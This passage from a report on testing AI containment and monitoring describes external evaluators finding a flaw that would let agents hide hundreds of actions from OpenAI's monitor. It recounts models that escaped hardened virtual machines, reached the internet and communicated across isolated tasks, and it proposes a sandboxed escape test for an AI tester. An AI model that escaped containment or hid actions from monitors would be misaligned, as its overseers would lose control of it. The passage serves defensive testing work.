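Podala Narasimha warns of policy drift, in which rules spread across several tools gradually stop agreeing without anyone deciding to change them. The company can run the six acceptance tests every night and before any change goes live. The nightly tests need one extra sandbox, a small addition to the 200 daily runs.

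A fix also needs to be retested, ideally by whoever found the problem. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

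### Using AI systems as testers

An AI tester can search for ways around the controls that nobody thought to include in a fixed set of probes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

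They worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure and had access to code and configuration details, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression program used in Node.js, Bun and Envoy. OpenAI's earlier fixed checks could hardly have tested for it, because nobody knew about it yet.

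The build-repair company could ask a tester to move a harmless marked file from a copy of the sandbox to a server that stands in for the internet. That server should be inside a larger closed network, so that a successful escape reaches no real systems. The copy should contain fake credentials and no customer data, and a separate system should be able to disconnect the copy from the network and stop the tester. A person can confirm success by checking whether the file arrived, instead of relying on the tester's account.

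This kind of testing creates its own risks. The tester is trying to do what the controls exist to prevent, and the July incident also began with agents working on hacking tasks. The test findings would show an attacker the company's weaknesses, so few people should have access to them, and ordinary agents should have none. The copy can also differ from the real system, so an attack route may exist in one but not the other.

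If the tester finds nothing, the company learns only that this model didn't find a way out with the time and information it had. A stronger model might find one, so continuous testing helps by letting each new model search again. The company should record the model, the number of attempts and the computing time beside every clean result. When a tester finds a route, the company should close it and add a harmless version of it to the nightly probes, so that catching the same mistake later doesn't depend on a model rediscovering it.
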